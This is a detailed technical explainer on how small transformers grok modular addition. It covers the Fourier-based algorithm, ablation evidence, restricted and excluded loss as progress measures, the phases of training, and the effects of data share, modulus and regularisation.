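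They also approximated all of the roughly 1.4 million logits as a weighted sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the key frequencies. This approximation has only five adjustable weights, but it explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the real logits with it reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

A close fit of this kind describes the neuron layer's output but does not show how the layer computes it. The pizza network's logits fit the same formula even more closely, although its attention cannot multiply.

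### Individual neurons

At a single frequency, the waves for *a* and *b* give nine terms: a constant, the cosine and sine of each number, and the four products of a wave in *a* with a wave in *b*. Nanda and colleagues fitted a combination of these terms to each neuron's activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the terms at one key frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

They grouped these 433 neurons by frequency and looked at each group's output weights. The 44 neurons with frequency 14, for example, affect the logits almost entirely through the cosine and sine of frequency 14. The network therefore handles each frequency largely separately until it adds up the logits. Nanda explained on AXRP that only two combinations of the nine terms in a group matter for the output: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)).

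These fits connect the neurons to the output map, but they leave out 79 neurons, and a neuron counts as well fitted even if the formula misses almost 15% of its variance. The fits can't rule out that the missing part is small but important.

### Replacing and removing parts

Ablations can. Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the computation with what the algorithm says they should contain, or removed those parts altogether.

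| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) parts of the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key-frequency parts of the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons used by the output map | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep the rest | 5.27 |

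Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%, so what the formulas miss matters little. Discarding everything in the logits except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the discarded parts were slightly harmful. Removing any one key frequency, in contrast, raised the loss considerably. Removing the ten combinations of neurons made the network worse than random guessing, which has a loss of 4.73.

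To ablate the logits, Nanda and colleagues first run the network on all 12,769 pairs, then remove waves from the complete table of results. On AXRP, Nanda agreed that this is strange and that people could reasonably object to it. Each cleaned-up logit depends on the network's output for every other pair, so some of the improvement may come from averaging out noise, which the network itself cannot do. The ablation of the ten combinations avoids this problem because it changes the activations for one pair at a time, and it still halved the loss. This difference matters because Nanda and colleagues later turned the logit ablations into their progress measures.

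Ablations are also of limited use on their own. They show that the network relies on these waves and on nothing else of importance, but they would do much the same damage to a network that combined the same waves by a different formula. The evidence for the formula itself comes from the matching coefficients in the output map. The case for the algorithm is convincing because each kind of evidence supports parts of it that the others don't.

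### The same algorithm in other runs

The five frequencies have no special importance, since other networks trained in the same way learned mostly different ones. Nanda and colleagues trained four more, and each ended up with three or four key frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network. In all four, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to 6.5 or more, and removing all other frequencies lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

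Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data. They report that every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm, though not always as cleanly. A network trained on 80% of the addition table used only two frequencies, and the cosine formula explained just 64% of the variance in its logits.

The formula also fit less well when Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, randomly switching off 20% of the neurons at each training step. It explained 71% to 74% of the variance in these networks' logits. The networks used eight or nine frequencies, and their embeddings were no longer sparse. The researchers suspect that the networks needed more training and that dropout favours redundancy.

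### What remains unexplained

The biggest remaining gap is in the neuron layer. Neither Yip et al. nor He et al. analysed the network that Nanda et al. studied. Their networks have fixed attention or none, whereas two attention heads in the original network form some of the products before the neuron layer. The original network's neurons probably also combine spread-out phases to cancel errors, but this is an inference from similar networks.

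The explanation is incomplete even for the pizza network. Yip and colleagues used it to prove an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair. Their limit was 48% to 70%, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the network spaces its rectangles, since errors in neighbouring parts of the curve partly cancel.

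The 79 neurons that no single frequency fits well also lack a detailed explanation, as does the unused sixth frequency in the embedding. The frequencies a network ends up with depend on how they compete during training, which can't be determined from the finished weights. In a later comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the original 2022 write-up of this work, Nanda called the result "genuinely detailed, rigorous and successfully reverse-engineered", but acknowledged that the researchers didn't fully understand some details of even this network.

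## Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues applied the logit ablations they had used on the finished network to checkpoints from throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the constant and key-frequency parts of the logits. It estimates how well the network would do with the Fourier multiplication algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing the key-frequency parts, so it estimates how well the network would do without the algorithm.

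As the algorithm forms, restricted loss should fall and excluded loss should rise. The rise in excluded loss means that the network has come to depend on the part that the ablation removes, not that the network is getting worse.

### Computing the measures

The procedure for one checkpoint has four steps:

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs. For each of the 113 possible answers, arrange the logits in a table with one row for each value of *a* and one column for each value of *b*.
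2. Use the two-input Fourier transform to write each table as a sum of waves.
3. For restricted loss, keep the constant and the waves cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) at the key frequencies, and set all the others to zero. For excluded loss, set only those key-frequency waves to zero and keep the rest.
4. Add the remaining waves back together to get new logits for every pair, then compute the loss.

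According to *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of reading notes on the paper, the original code does step 2 by writing out each wave as a list of values, one for each pair, and measuring how much of that wave the logits contain. This gives the same result as a standard Fourier routine, which the code doesn't call.

Nanda and colleagues give two different counts of the waves they keep. They keep 20 terms and the constant in their definition of restricted loss, but 40 terms when they report the ablation of the finished network. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, repeated the analysis on what appears to be the same network, since it has the same five key frequencies and the same 79 neurons that no single frequency fits well. Balcells credits Nanda with most of the code for tracking training, and that code helps to explain the two counts.

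For each key frequency, the code keeps two waves, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)). Each combines two products, such as cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) and sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), so five frequencies involve 20 products but only ten waves. The figure of 40 probably comes from counting all eight non-constant terms at each key frequency, including the waves in *a* or *b* alone. Keeping all 40 is a looser restriction, which fits the results. The ablation with 40 terms cut the loss by 70%, while keeping only the ten waves cut it by a factor of about 190 in Balcells's replication.

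Nanda and colleagues don't say which pairs they average over for restricted loss. Balcells computed it on all the pairs and on the training pairs alone, and the two curves were identical. Balcells takes this as a sign that only the general solution uses the key frequencies, since otherwise the loss should be lower on the training pairs. But the curves would match even if the memorizing solution used those frequencies too, because the ten waves depend on *a* and *b* only through their sum. A training pair and a test pair with the same sum therefore always get the same restricted logits, and the two averages can differ only because some sums are slightly more common in the training set.

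The choice of data matters a great deal for excluded loss. The code uses the training pairs, as the paper specifies, although Balcells's text mistakenly describes a loss over the entire dataset. The code removes one frequency at a time and draws five curves, whereas the main version in the paper removes all five frequencies together. Although excluded loss is an average over training pairs, step 2 also uses the logits for the test pairs, so the measure depends on the network's outputs for those pairs but not on their correct answers.

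### A constructed example

A made-up network shows how the two measures behave. Its logits are the sum of a memorised part and a general part. The memorised part adds *m* to the right answer's logit on training pairs, but on each test pair it adds *m* to the logit of one wrong answer. The general part adds *g* to the right answer's logit on every pair. Any logit that neither part adds to is zero. During training, *g* grows and *m* shrinks, while *m* + *g* stays at 10. In this example, the ablations separate the two parts perfectly.

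| *m* | *g* | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 4.73 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 2.78 | 6.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.005 | 2.78 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.005 | 4.73 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

When *m* is 5, for example, removing the general part leaves a logit of 5 for the right answer to a training question and 0 for each of the other 112 answers. The right answer then has a probability of *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 112), or 57%, so the excluded loss is −ln 0.57 = 0.56.

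The training loss never changes, because the right answer always has a logit of 10 on training pairs. Test accuracy is zero until *g* exceeds *m*, then jumps to 100%. In the second row the network still gets every test question wrong, but restricted loss has already fallen from 4.73 to 2.78.

The example also shows why excluded loss needs the training data. On training pairs, either part can produce the right answer, so removing one shows how much the network relied on it. On test pairs, removing the general part would leave only the memorised part, which gives wrong answers. The loss would then fall from 10.0 to 4.73 as *m* shrank, only because the network became less confident in those wrong answers.

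Equal changes in *g* don't produce equal changes in the measures. Excluded loss rises by 0.03 when *g* goes from 0 to 2, but by almost 2 when *g* goes from 8 to 10. Both measures are losses, so the softmax makes them respond nonlinearly to *g*, as it does the ordinary loss. Nanda and colleagues also plot, over training, the size of each cosine wave in the logits, which corresponds more directly to *g*.

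In the example, test loss starts to fall as soon as the general part appears, but in the real run it stayed flat for thousands of epochs while excluded loss rose. This is likely because the training loss constrains the memorised part only on training pairs. On test pairs, the memorised part need not shrink as fast as the general part grows, so it can outweigh the general part for longer.

### Whether memorised answers stay out of the key frequencies

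The example assumed that the ablations separate the two parts perfectly. In a real network, this depends on how memorised answers are distributed over the waves of the Fourier transform. Nanda and colleagues expect them to be spread over all the waves, because they should have no periodic pattern. If a table of logits were completely irregular, removing ten of its 12,769 waves would reduce its variance by only about 0.08%. Early in the real run, excluded loss falls along with training loss while the network memorises, which supports the assumption that memorised answers are spread out.

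Memorised answers are still partly regular because they are correct on the training pairs. A table of correct answers contains all 56 frequencies in equal amounts, so some of the memorised part ends up in the key frequencies. In the first row of the example, *m* is 10 and the network has learned no general rule. If the wrong answers on test pairs are random, keeping only the five key frequencies would put the right answer's logit about 0.26 above the average on both training and test pairs. Restricted loss would then start at about 4.47 instead of 4.73.

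That is a small error in the loss, but it affects accuracy far more. A lead of 0.26 would usually be enough to give the right answer the highest logit, so this network could seem to answer almost every test question correctly after the ablation. This happens because the transform combines the logits of all pairs with the same sum, which passes memorised answers from training pairs to test pairs. Nanda and colleagues also plot the network's accuracy with only the key frequencies kept, and this leak is a reason to put less weight on that curve than on restricted loss.

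### Key frequencies and hindsight

Both measures require a list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues get from the fully trained network. They apply the Fourier transform to the neuron-logit map and pick the frequencies with coefficients well above zero. For each neuron, Balcells instead found the frequency that accounts for most of its activation, and got the same five frequencies.

The key frequencies differ from run to run, so someone watching a new run at epoch 5,000 wouldn't know which waves to keep. The published curves, which could only be drawn after the run, show that the waves the network ended up using had been growing for a long time.

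Choosing the key frequencies from the final network can also distort the curves. If the network used another frequency for a while and then dropped it, restricted loss would discard that frequency and excluded loss would keep it, as if it were part of the memorised solution. Both measures would then understate how much the network relied on the general algorithm at the time.

An observer could have guessed the key frequencies before training ended, but not from the start. Balcells tracked the embedding through training and found small peaks at two of the key frequencies by epoch 200. All five were visible after 7,000 epochs, about 2,000 epochs before test loss began to fall. Even then, the embedding alone could have misled the observer, because it also contained a sixth frequency that was largely unused.

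In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to remove each of the 56 frequencies in turn, compute the excluded loss each time, and take the highest value. This doesn't require a list of key frequencies, so a researcher could compute it at any checkpoint during training. They report that the resulting curves are broadly similar to the originals, but they don't show them.

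The maximum covers a smaller range than the original measure because, when one frequency is missing, the network can still find the right answer using the other four. Balcells did a similar test on the finished network, removing the contribution of one group of neurons at a time. The loss rose to between 0.0002 and 0.024, depending on the frequency. This is at least 900 times the normal loss, so the effect is clear on a logarithmic scale. Removing all five frequencies, by contrast, makes the network worse than random guessing.

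The same method does not work for restricted loss. Keeping the waves in *a* + *b* at all 56 frequencies averages the logits over all pairs with the same sum. In the constructed example, about 30% of those pairs are training pairs, so with *m* at 10 and *g* at 0, the right answer would get an average logit of about 3 and wrong answers about 0.06. Restricted loss would be 1.94, and every answer would be right, although the network had only memorised. Restricting the logits to five frequencies keeps this effect of memorisation small, but those five can be chosen only in hindsight.

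Restricted and excluded loss are also hard to define for networks that never generalise, because these networks have no key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained one such network without weight decay and found that its "full excluded loss" did not rise, though they did not specify which frequencies they removed. This is a useful check, because a measure that rose in every long training run could not be used to track generalisation.

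Taking the maximum makes it unnecessary to know which frequencies the network will use, but one must still know that it adds using waves. Someone who hadn't worked out the algorithm would have no reason to take a Fourier transform. Later researchers have looked for measures that can be used without knowing the algorithm.

### Sparsity in the Fourier basis

Nanda and colleagues track two supporting quantities alongside their main measures. One of them, the Gini coefficient, requires the Fourier transform but no list of frequencies. Economists use it to describe how unequally a country's income is distributed. Here it describes how unequally the size of a weight matrix is distributed among waves. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the sizes of the waves in order from smallest to largest, the coefficient is

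*G* = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ), with *i* running from 1 to *n*.

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all the waves are equally large and close to 1 if a single wave accounts for nearly everything. If the waves at five of the 56 frequencies are equally large and the rest are zero, it is 0.91. A random embedding of the size used here would have a coefficient of about 0.03, because random numbers contain all the waves in nearly equal amounts.

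The researchers compute the coefficient for both the embedding and the neuron-logit map. It depends only on the weights, so computing it requires no test data or ablation. But in the main run it rises sharply only around the time test loss falls, so it gives less early warning than excluded loss does.

In one-layer networks trained with weight decay on 40% to 90% of the addition table, the final coefficient was between 0.62 and 0.80 for the embedding and between 0.77 and 0.91 for the neuron-logit map. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout instead of weight decay make it harder to conclude from these values that a network has to become sparse in the Fourier basis before it can generalise.

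| Dropout rate | Test loss | Gini, embedding | Gini, neuron-logit map | Key frequencies | Variance in logits explained by cosine formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.19 to 0.20 | 0.45 to 0.46 | 8 or 9 | 71% to 74% |
| 50%, first network | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.26 | 0.56 | 6 | 89% |
| 50%, second network | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 5 | 88% |
| 50%, third network | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.25 | 0.54 | 7 | 86% |

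The researchers suggest two explanations, too little training and redundancy. Too little training could account for the networks with 20% dropout, which still had a substantial test loss. It's a poor explanation for the two networks with losses below 10⁻⁸, which did better on the test set than the main network. Their logits mostly follow the cosine formula, yet their embeddings are much less sparse than those of the networks trained with weight decay. Redundancy seems more likely, since randomly dropping half the neurons on every training step favors spreading the computation widely.

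A low Gini coefficient doesn't mean that a network has failed to learn the general algorithm, because sparsity partly depends on the form of regularisation. A threshold based on networks trained with weight decay would miss some that generalise very well. In dropout networks, the less sparse neuron-logit map also makes it harder to tell key frequencies from the rest. This affects the main measures, restricted loss and excluded loss, because both depend on which frequencies a researcher treats as key.

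In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani later imposed sparsity directly by adding a training penalty that favours sparse Fourier components in the embedding and output layers. Their networks bypassed grokking and trained up to three times faster. This suggests that sparsity can help a network reach the general solution, although the dropout networks show that a high degree of sparsity isn't necessary.

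### The sum of squared weights

The other supporting quantity is the sum of the network's squared weights, which can be computed without knowing the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues track it because weight decay should reduce it once the training loss is close to zero. In Balcells's replication, the sum was about 3.5 times as large just after memorisation, around epoch 1,000, as after grokking ended.

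Weight decay alone would have achieved the same reduction in about 630 epochs, because shrinking every weight by 0.1% per step shrinks the sum of squared weights by about 0.2%. The actual reduction took more than 10,000 epochs. For most of that time, the updates that fit the training data must have been counteracting weight decay, so the sum could fall only as the network came to fit the same data with smaller weights.

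*The Geometry of Grokking* (Mușat, 2025) formalises this idea. Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and Mușat argues that after memorisation, training in effect searches among them for the one with the smallest weights. If so, the sum of squared weights is close to the quantity that training minimises during the plateau, which would explain why the sum falls while the training loss hardly changes. The proof applies in the limit of an infinitely small learning rate and infinitely weak weight decay. It only approximately describes the 2023 run, which used finite values of both and a cross-entropy loss that can approach zero but never reach it.

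## The three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues divide the main run into three phases: memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400), circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) and cleanup (9,400 to 14,000). A circuit is the weights and activations in a network that together carry out one identifiable computation, here the Fourier multiplication algorithm. The measures settle after epoch 14,000.

| Measure | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
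|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls quickly | flat | ends slightly lower |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls with training loss | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficients | nearly flat | rise slowly | rise sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

During memorisation, the network learns nearly 4,000 training answers without using the key frequencies it will later depend on. Excluded loss falls together with training loss, so removing those frequencies makes little difference. Restricted loss stays high because the key frequencies alone give almost no information about the answer yet. The weights grow because the pressure to fit the training data is still much stronger than weight decay.

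Circuit formation takes 8,000 epochs, during which training and test loss both stay nearly flat. Meanwhile, excluded loss rises above training loss, which means that the network gets more and more of its training answers from the key frequencies. It switches from one method to another without getting noticeably worse on the training examples. Nanda and colleagues infer from the falling sum of squared weights that weight decay probably drives the switch.

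In the cleanup phase, test loss finally drops, and the embedding and the neuron-logit map quickly become sparser in the Fourier basis. Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay removes what is left of the memorised answers because the circuit now solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation requires.

### Why accuracy jumps during cleanup

In the main run, the network learns the general rule before test accuracy jumps. The jump comes after excluded loss has stopped rising. This delay is possible because test accuracy depends on everything that contributes to the logits, including the memorised part of the network. On an unseen pair, that part can still give a wrong answer a large logit, and the network outputs the circuit's answer only if that answer's logit is larger.

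The made-up network from the earlier example of the two measures can show this. Suppose the general part always adds 8 to the right answer's logit, the memorised part adds *m* to one wrong answer's logit on each test pair, and only *m* changes.

| *m* on test pairs | Test loss | Test accuracy | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.02 | 0% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 2.13 | 0% | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 100% | 0.04 |
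| 4 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.04 |

Here accuracy goes from 0% to 100% even though the general part doesn't improve at all. In the real run, the circuit also keeps growing during cleanup, so the curves alone can't show how much of the jump comes from that growth and how much from the removal of memorization.

Accuracy measured using only the key frequencies also improves before ordinary test accuracy does. Nanda and colleagues take this as a sign that the network can generalise before it has removed the noise, although this accuracy is weaker evidence than restricted loss because memorised answers leak into it.

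### How gradual the change is

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual. They are right that it starts early, because excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall while test loss is still flat. If the network had found the solution by a random search, neither curve should have moved steadily beforehand.

But the change speeds up, and the restricted loss curve bends where test loss starts to drop. The softmax alone could produce this bend, but Nanda and colleagues report that the curves for the sizes of the cosine waves in the logits also bend at the phase boundaries.

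In a speculative appendix, "Progress measures for grokking" suggests why a circuit might form at an increasing rate. The circuit's parts are useful only in combination, so while all of them are rough, improving one hardly lowers the loss. As each part improves, the gradient on the others grows.

Nanda and colleagues also write that the circuit forms well before the jump. The levelling off of excluded loss is weak evidence for this, because excluded loss measures how well the network performs without the circuit. Once the network can do almost nothing without it, the circuit could double in strength and excluded loss would hardly change. Restricted loss does respond to the circuit's strength, and it is still falling during cleanup.

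575-lab examined the timing more closely in an independent run. Its network ended up using four frequencies. For each one, 575-lab found the plane in the embedding where the 113 numbers should lie on a circle and measured how much of the variation in that plane followed the frequency. The table gives the epoch at which this fraction passed 90%, along with each frequency's share of the variance in the whole embedding.

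| | Frequency 34 | Frequency 21 | Frequency 44 | Frequency 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at epoch 1,000 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Share at the jump | 14.4% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 8.5% |
| Share at the end | 20.2% | 27.2% | 27.1% | 17.3% |
| Epoch of clean circle | 4,100 | 8,400 | 9,600 | 10,300 |

Test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017. Frequency 34 had formed a clean circle less than halfway to that point, while frequency 26 formed one only afterwards. The four frequencies together accounted for 12% of the embedding's variance at epoch 1,000, 54% at the jump in test accuracy and 92% at the end of training. Some of the last increase is cleanup, because a frequency's share also rises when the rest of the embedding shrinks. Still, in this run at least, part of the circuit formed around the time of the jump rather than well before it.

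The network also learned waves that later faded. One, at frequency 25, reached 7% of the variance at epoch 12,000. The embedding hardly changed between epochs 15,000 and 40,000.

The phase boundaries are also a matter of judgement. Nanda and colleagues give no rule for placing them and seem to have chosen them by looking at the curves. One could equally define a stage from about epoch 8,000 to 12,000, when the circuit develops fastest, which would span their boundary between circuit formation and cleanup. The two processes overlap. The circuit keeps getting stronger during cleanup, and the rise in excluded loss during circuit formation means that the model already relies less on memorisation to answer the training examples.

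### Runs from other starting points

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on the four other networks they had trained with the same settings. The curves had much the same shapes, so the same three phases fit all five runs. Memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400 in every run, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs.

Manir and Rupa found a similar contrast in attention-free networks trained to add modulo 97. Five networks with two layers of neurons all reached 99% accuracy on the training data by step 2,000. Three reached 99% on the test data at steps 22,000, 28,000 and 34,000. A fourth took until step 212,000, and the fifth still had not reached 99% when training stopped at step 400,000.

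Even with the same starting weights, training can produce different results. 575-lab ran its experiment twice with the same settings, random seed and training pairs. One network ended up with four frequencies and perfect test accuracy, the other with five frequencies and 99.84%. 575-lab attributes the difference to rounding on the graphics processor, which can vary between sessions, and whose effects grow over 40,000 steps of training.

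### The amount of data and the modulus

Grokking occurs only with an intermediate amount of data. Nanda and colleagues trained one-layer networks on different shares of the addition table modulo 113 and got three kinds of result:

| Share of the table used for training | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | memorises, with no grokking in 40,000 epochs |
| 30% to 50% | groks, sooner with more data |
| 60% or more | generalises at once |

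The training loss fell at about the same speed in all these runs, so the amount of data affected the time taken to generalise but not the time taken to memorise. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising requires more complexity with every added pair, while the complexity of the general rule stays the same. With enough data, the rule is the easier solution from the start.

The lower limit depends partly on how long training runs. When Manir and Rupa trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the table modulo 97, all five runs grokked, reaching 99% test accuracy between step 32,000 and step 80,000. Three of the five would have counted as failures if training had stopped at step 40,000. Their transformer was four times as wide and had LayerNorm, so this doesn't prove that the modulo-113 networks would have grokked with more training, but it is safest to claim "no grokking at 20%" only for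 the first 40,000 epochs.

Changing the modulus also changes the size of the table. At modulus 109, Nanda and colleagues saw the same behaviour as at 113. At modulus 53, 30% of the table is only about 840 pairs, and networks never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but did grok with a weight decay of 5. The researchers suspect that memorising so few answers takes little weight, so only stronger weight decay pushes the network towards the general rule.

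More data also solves the problem. 575-lab kept weight decay at 1 but trained on half the table modulo 53, about 1,400 pairs. Training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 93 and test accuracy passed 90% at epoch 1,637.

At modulus 401, Nanda and colleagues could not produce grokking with 30% of all input pairs (about 48,000) at any of six weight decays from 0.3 to 8, because the networks generalised immediately. They then reduced the training data, keeping weight decay at 1. With 5% or 10% of the pairs, the networks memorised the training data and never generalised, while with 20% they again generalised immediately.

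Ten percent of the modulo-401 table is about 16,000 pairs, over four times as many as the main network needed to grok. At 20%, the modulo-401 networks succeeded immediately while the modulo-113 networks failed. So neither the number of training pairs nor their share of the table determines the outcome on its own. If modulus 401 produces grokking at some share, that share probably lies in the untested range between 10% and 20%.

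### Weight decay and its substitutes

Nanda and colleagues trained a network without weight decay. It did not grok, its excluded loss never rose, and it showed no sign of forming the circuit. They conclude that their networks need regularisation to grok on this task.

Not all networks need weight decay to grok. The division network of Power and colleagues grokked without it, though it took nearly a million steps. Sudden spikes in the loss, called slingshots, can accompany grokking in runs without weight decay, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that they act as implicit regularisation. Slingshots also appeared in their two-layer transformers, which did have weight decay. The spikes made the loss curves harder to read, but excluded loss still rose fairly smoothly before these networks grokked. Many of the one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so the spikes aren't necessary for grokking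 when there is weight decay.

The paper's appendix states that stronger weight decay makes networks grok sooner, and the caption of the accompanying figure agrees. But the epoch counts in the same paragraph show the opposite, with grokking taking about 3,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1, and 20,000 at 3. The counts for 0.3 and 3 were probably swapped. If they are switched back, weight decay times epochs is between 5,000 and 10,000 in all three cases, so the time to grok is roughly inversely proportional to weight decay.

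Too much weight decay may prevent grokking. Manir and Rupa trained networks with four layers of neurons and the GELU activation function, a smoother relative of ReLU. At a weight decay of 0.002, none of five runs grokked, and Manir and Rupa say the networks could not memorise the training data. At 0.0005, all five grokked, but these networks were also wider and had a higher learning rate, so weight decay may not account for the whole difference. Both sets of networks used a different optimiser from AdamW, so their weight decay values aren't comparable with those for AdamW.

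Dropout can replace weight decay. Nanda and colleagues report grokking in all three runs with 20% dropout and all three with 50%. They also tried 80% but don't report grokking at that rate.

An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the loss, did not produce grokking at any of the three strengths tested. Nanda and colleagues' explanation is that weight decay and dropout encourage a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the Fourier multiplication algorithm requires, while an L1 penalty favours using a few. That is plausible, but the experiment also changed how the penalty was applied. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, whereas the researchers put the L1 penalty into the loss, so the optimiser rescales its gradient along with the rest. The failure could be due to that difference or to the choice of strengths, rather than to L1 penalties in general.

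### Three more tasks

Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on three other tasks to find out whether limited data matters beyond clock arithmetic. They trained on each task both with an almost unlimited supply of new examples and with a small fixed set.

In the addition task, the network adds two five-digit numbers and outputs the sum as six digits. About 10 billion pairs are possible, so a network trained on new pairs at every step almost never gets the same pair twice. Its training and test loss therefore coincide, and it does not grok. The loss falls in several bumps as the network learns individual digits of the answer. One of these sudden improvements, around step 270, is invisible in the average loss because it overlaps with the end of another. A network trained on only 700 examples memorises them first and groks later.

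The repeated-sequence task uses a string of random symbols in which one stretch occurs twice, and the network has to predict the symbols of the second copy. The solution involves induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and predict the symbol that followed it. This takes two heads in different layers, and neither helps on this task without something like the other. With fresh data, training and test loss both dropped sharply as the induction heads formed, while with 512 examples the network grokked.

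In the third task, skip trigrams, each input is a sequence of numbers from 0 to 19 in which exactly one is 10 or higher, and the network has to output that number. It can do this by learning ten separate rules, one for each possible answer. The loss again dropped sharply without grokking when the network trained on fresh data, and the network grokked when it trained on 512 examples.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that a sudden improvement becomes grokking when data is limited. With plentiful data, memorising is impractical, so training and test loss fall together when the network learns the rule. When data is scarce, the network can reach a low training loss by memorising, and the improvement appears much later and only in the test loss.

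"Progress measures for grokking: using mechanistic interpretability to track training" calls limited data both necessary and sufficient for grokking in the last two tasks. "Sufficient" is too strong as a general rule, since the paper's own modular addition networks only memorised when they had just 10% of the table. The extra tasks also don't test the three phases, because the researchers showed only losses for them and didn't compute counterparts of restricted and excluded loss.

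### One stage of memorisation and two of generalisation

He et al. divided a grokking run differently. Their network had no attention, and they trained it on 75% of the addition table modulo 23, about 400 pairs, with a weight decay of 2. They tracked the total size of the weights, how concentrated each neuron's weights were on one frequency, and how closely each neuron's output phase matched twice its input phase.

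| Stage | Weights | Performance on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation, to about step 2,200 | grow quickly | wrong unless the reversed pair was in the training set |
| First generalisation stage, to about step 10,000 | keep growing | test loss drops sharply |
| Second generalisation stage, after step 10,000 | shrink | accuracy creeps up to 100% |

By the end of memorisation, test accuracy had already reached about 70% without real generalisation. The network adds the vectors for its two inputs before doing anything else, so it can't distinguish 5 + 8 from 8 + 5. If it has memorised one, it also gets the other right. With 75% of the table used for training, about 72% of the test pairs have their reversed version in the training set, and the network got all the rest wrong.

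During memorisation, the network first learned the pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders, which in effect appeared twice as often. By about step 1,000 it had learned these, while its accuracy on pairs that appeared in only one order had fallen to zero. It memorised those pairs afterwards.

At the end of memorisation, most neurons already had one dominant frequency but still contained traces of others, a state He et al. call a perturbed Fourier solution. In the first generalisation stage, fitting the data strengthened each neuron's dominant frequency while weight decay pruned the others. By the second stage, the training loss was so close to zero that weight decay drove almost all the remaining change, and progress became very slow.

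He et al. agree with Nanda et al. that weight decay removes leftovers of memorisation and that the general solution starts to form before test performance is good, but the two accounts differ on what happens to the weights. In Nanda et al.'s main run, modulo 113, the sum of squared weights falls throughout circuit formation, and fastest when test loss drops. In He et al.'s run, the weights are still growing when test loss drops, and the cleanup, which He et al. describe as rapid, happens during that growth.

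The settings probably explain some of this. He and colleagues used a learning rate a tenth as large, so even at twice the strength, weight decay shrank the weights by only 0.02% per step, compared with 0.1% in the main run. They also used far more of the table, and they didn't compute restricted or excluded loss, so their stages can't be matched exactly to the three phases. But their run shows that a network can improve sharply on unseen pairs while its weights as a whole are getting larger.

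## Whether the growing circuit causes the jump in test accuracy

Excluded and restricted loss change before test accuracy does, but a progress measure must also be causally linked to the jump. Nanda and colleagues argue for this link in four steps, but describe the evidence for their overall explanation as only suggestive.

| Step in the argument | Evidence in the 2023 paper | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
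| Memorised answers and the general rule both fit the training data | Excluded loss rises while training loss stays flat | Ablation of checkpoints |
| The general rule needs smaller weights for the same training loss | The sum of squared weights falls as the circuit grows | Correlation |
| Weight decay therefore moves the network to the general rule | A network without weight decay does not grok | Intervention on training |
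| Test accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the memorised answers | Test loss drops while the weights shrink fastest | Correlation |

The second step compares the two solutions at the same training loss because neither has a fixed size: larger weights can always reduce the cross-entropy loss a little further. Only the third step is based on an experiment that changes training, and the paper shows that result for a single network.

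### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues developed the second step into a theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. The training loss pushes logits up, while weight decay pushes weights down. If two circuits both give the right answers on the training data, a network can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

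For grokking, the general circuit must also be slower to learn than memorisation. Otherwise the network would generalise from the start.

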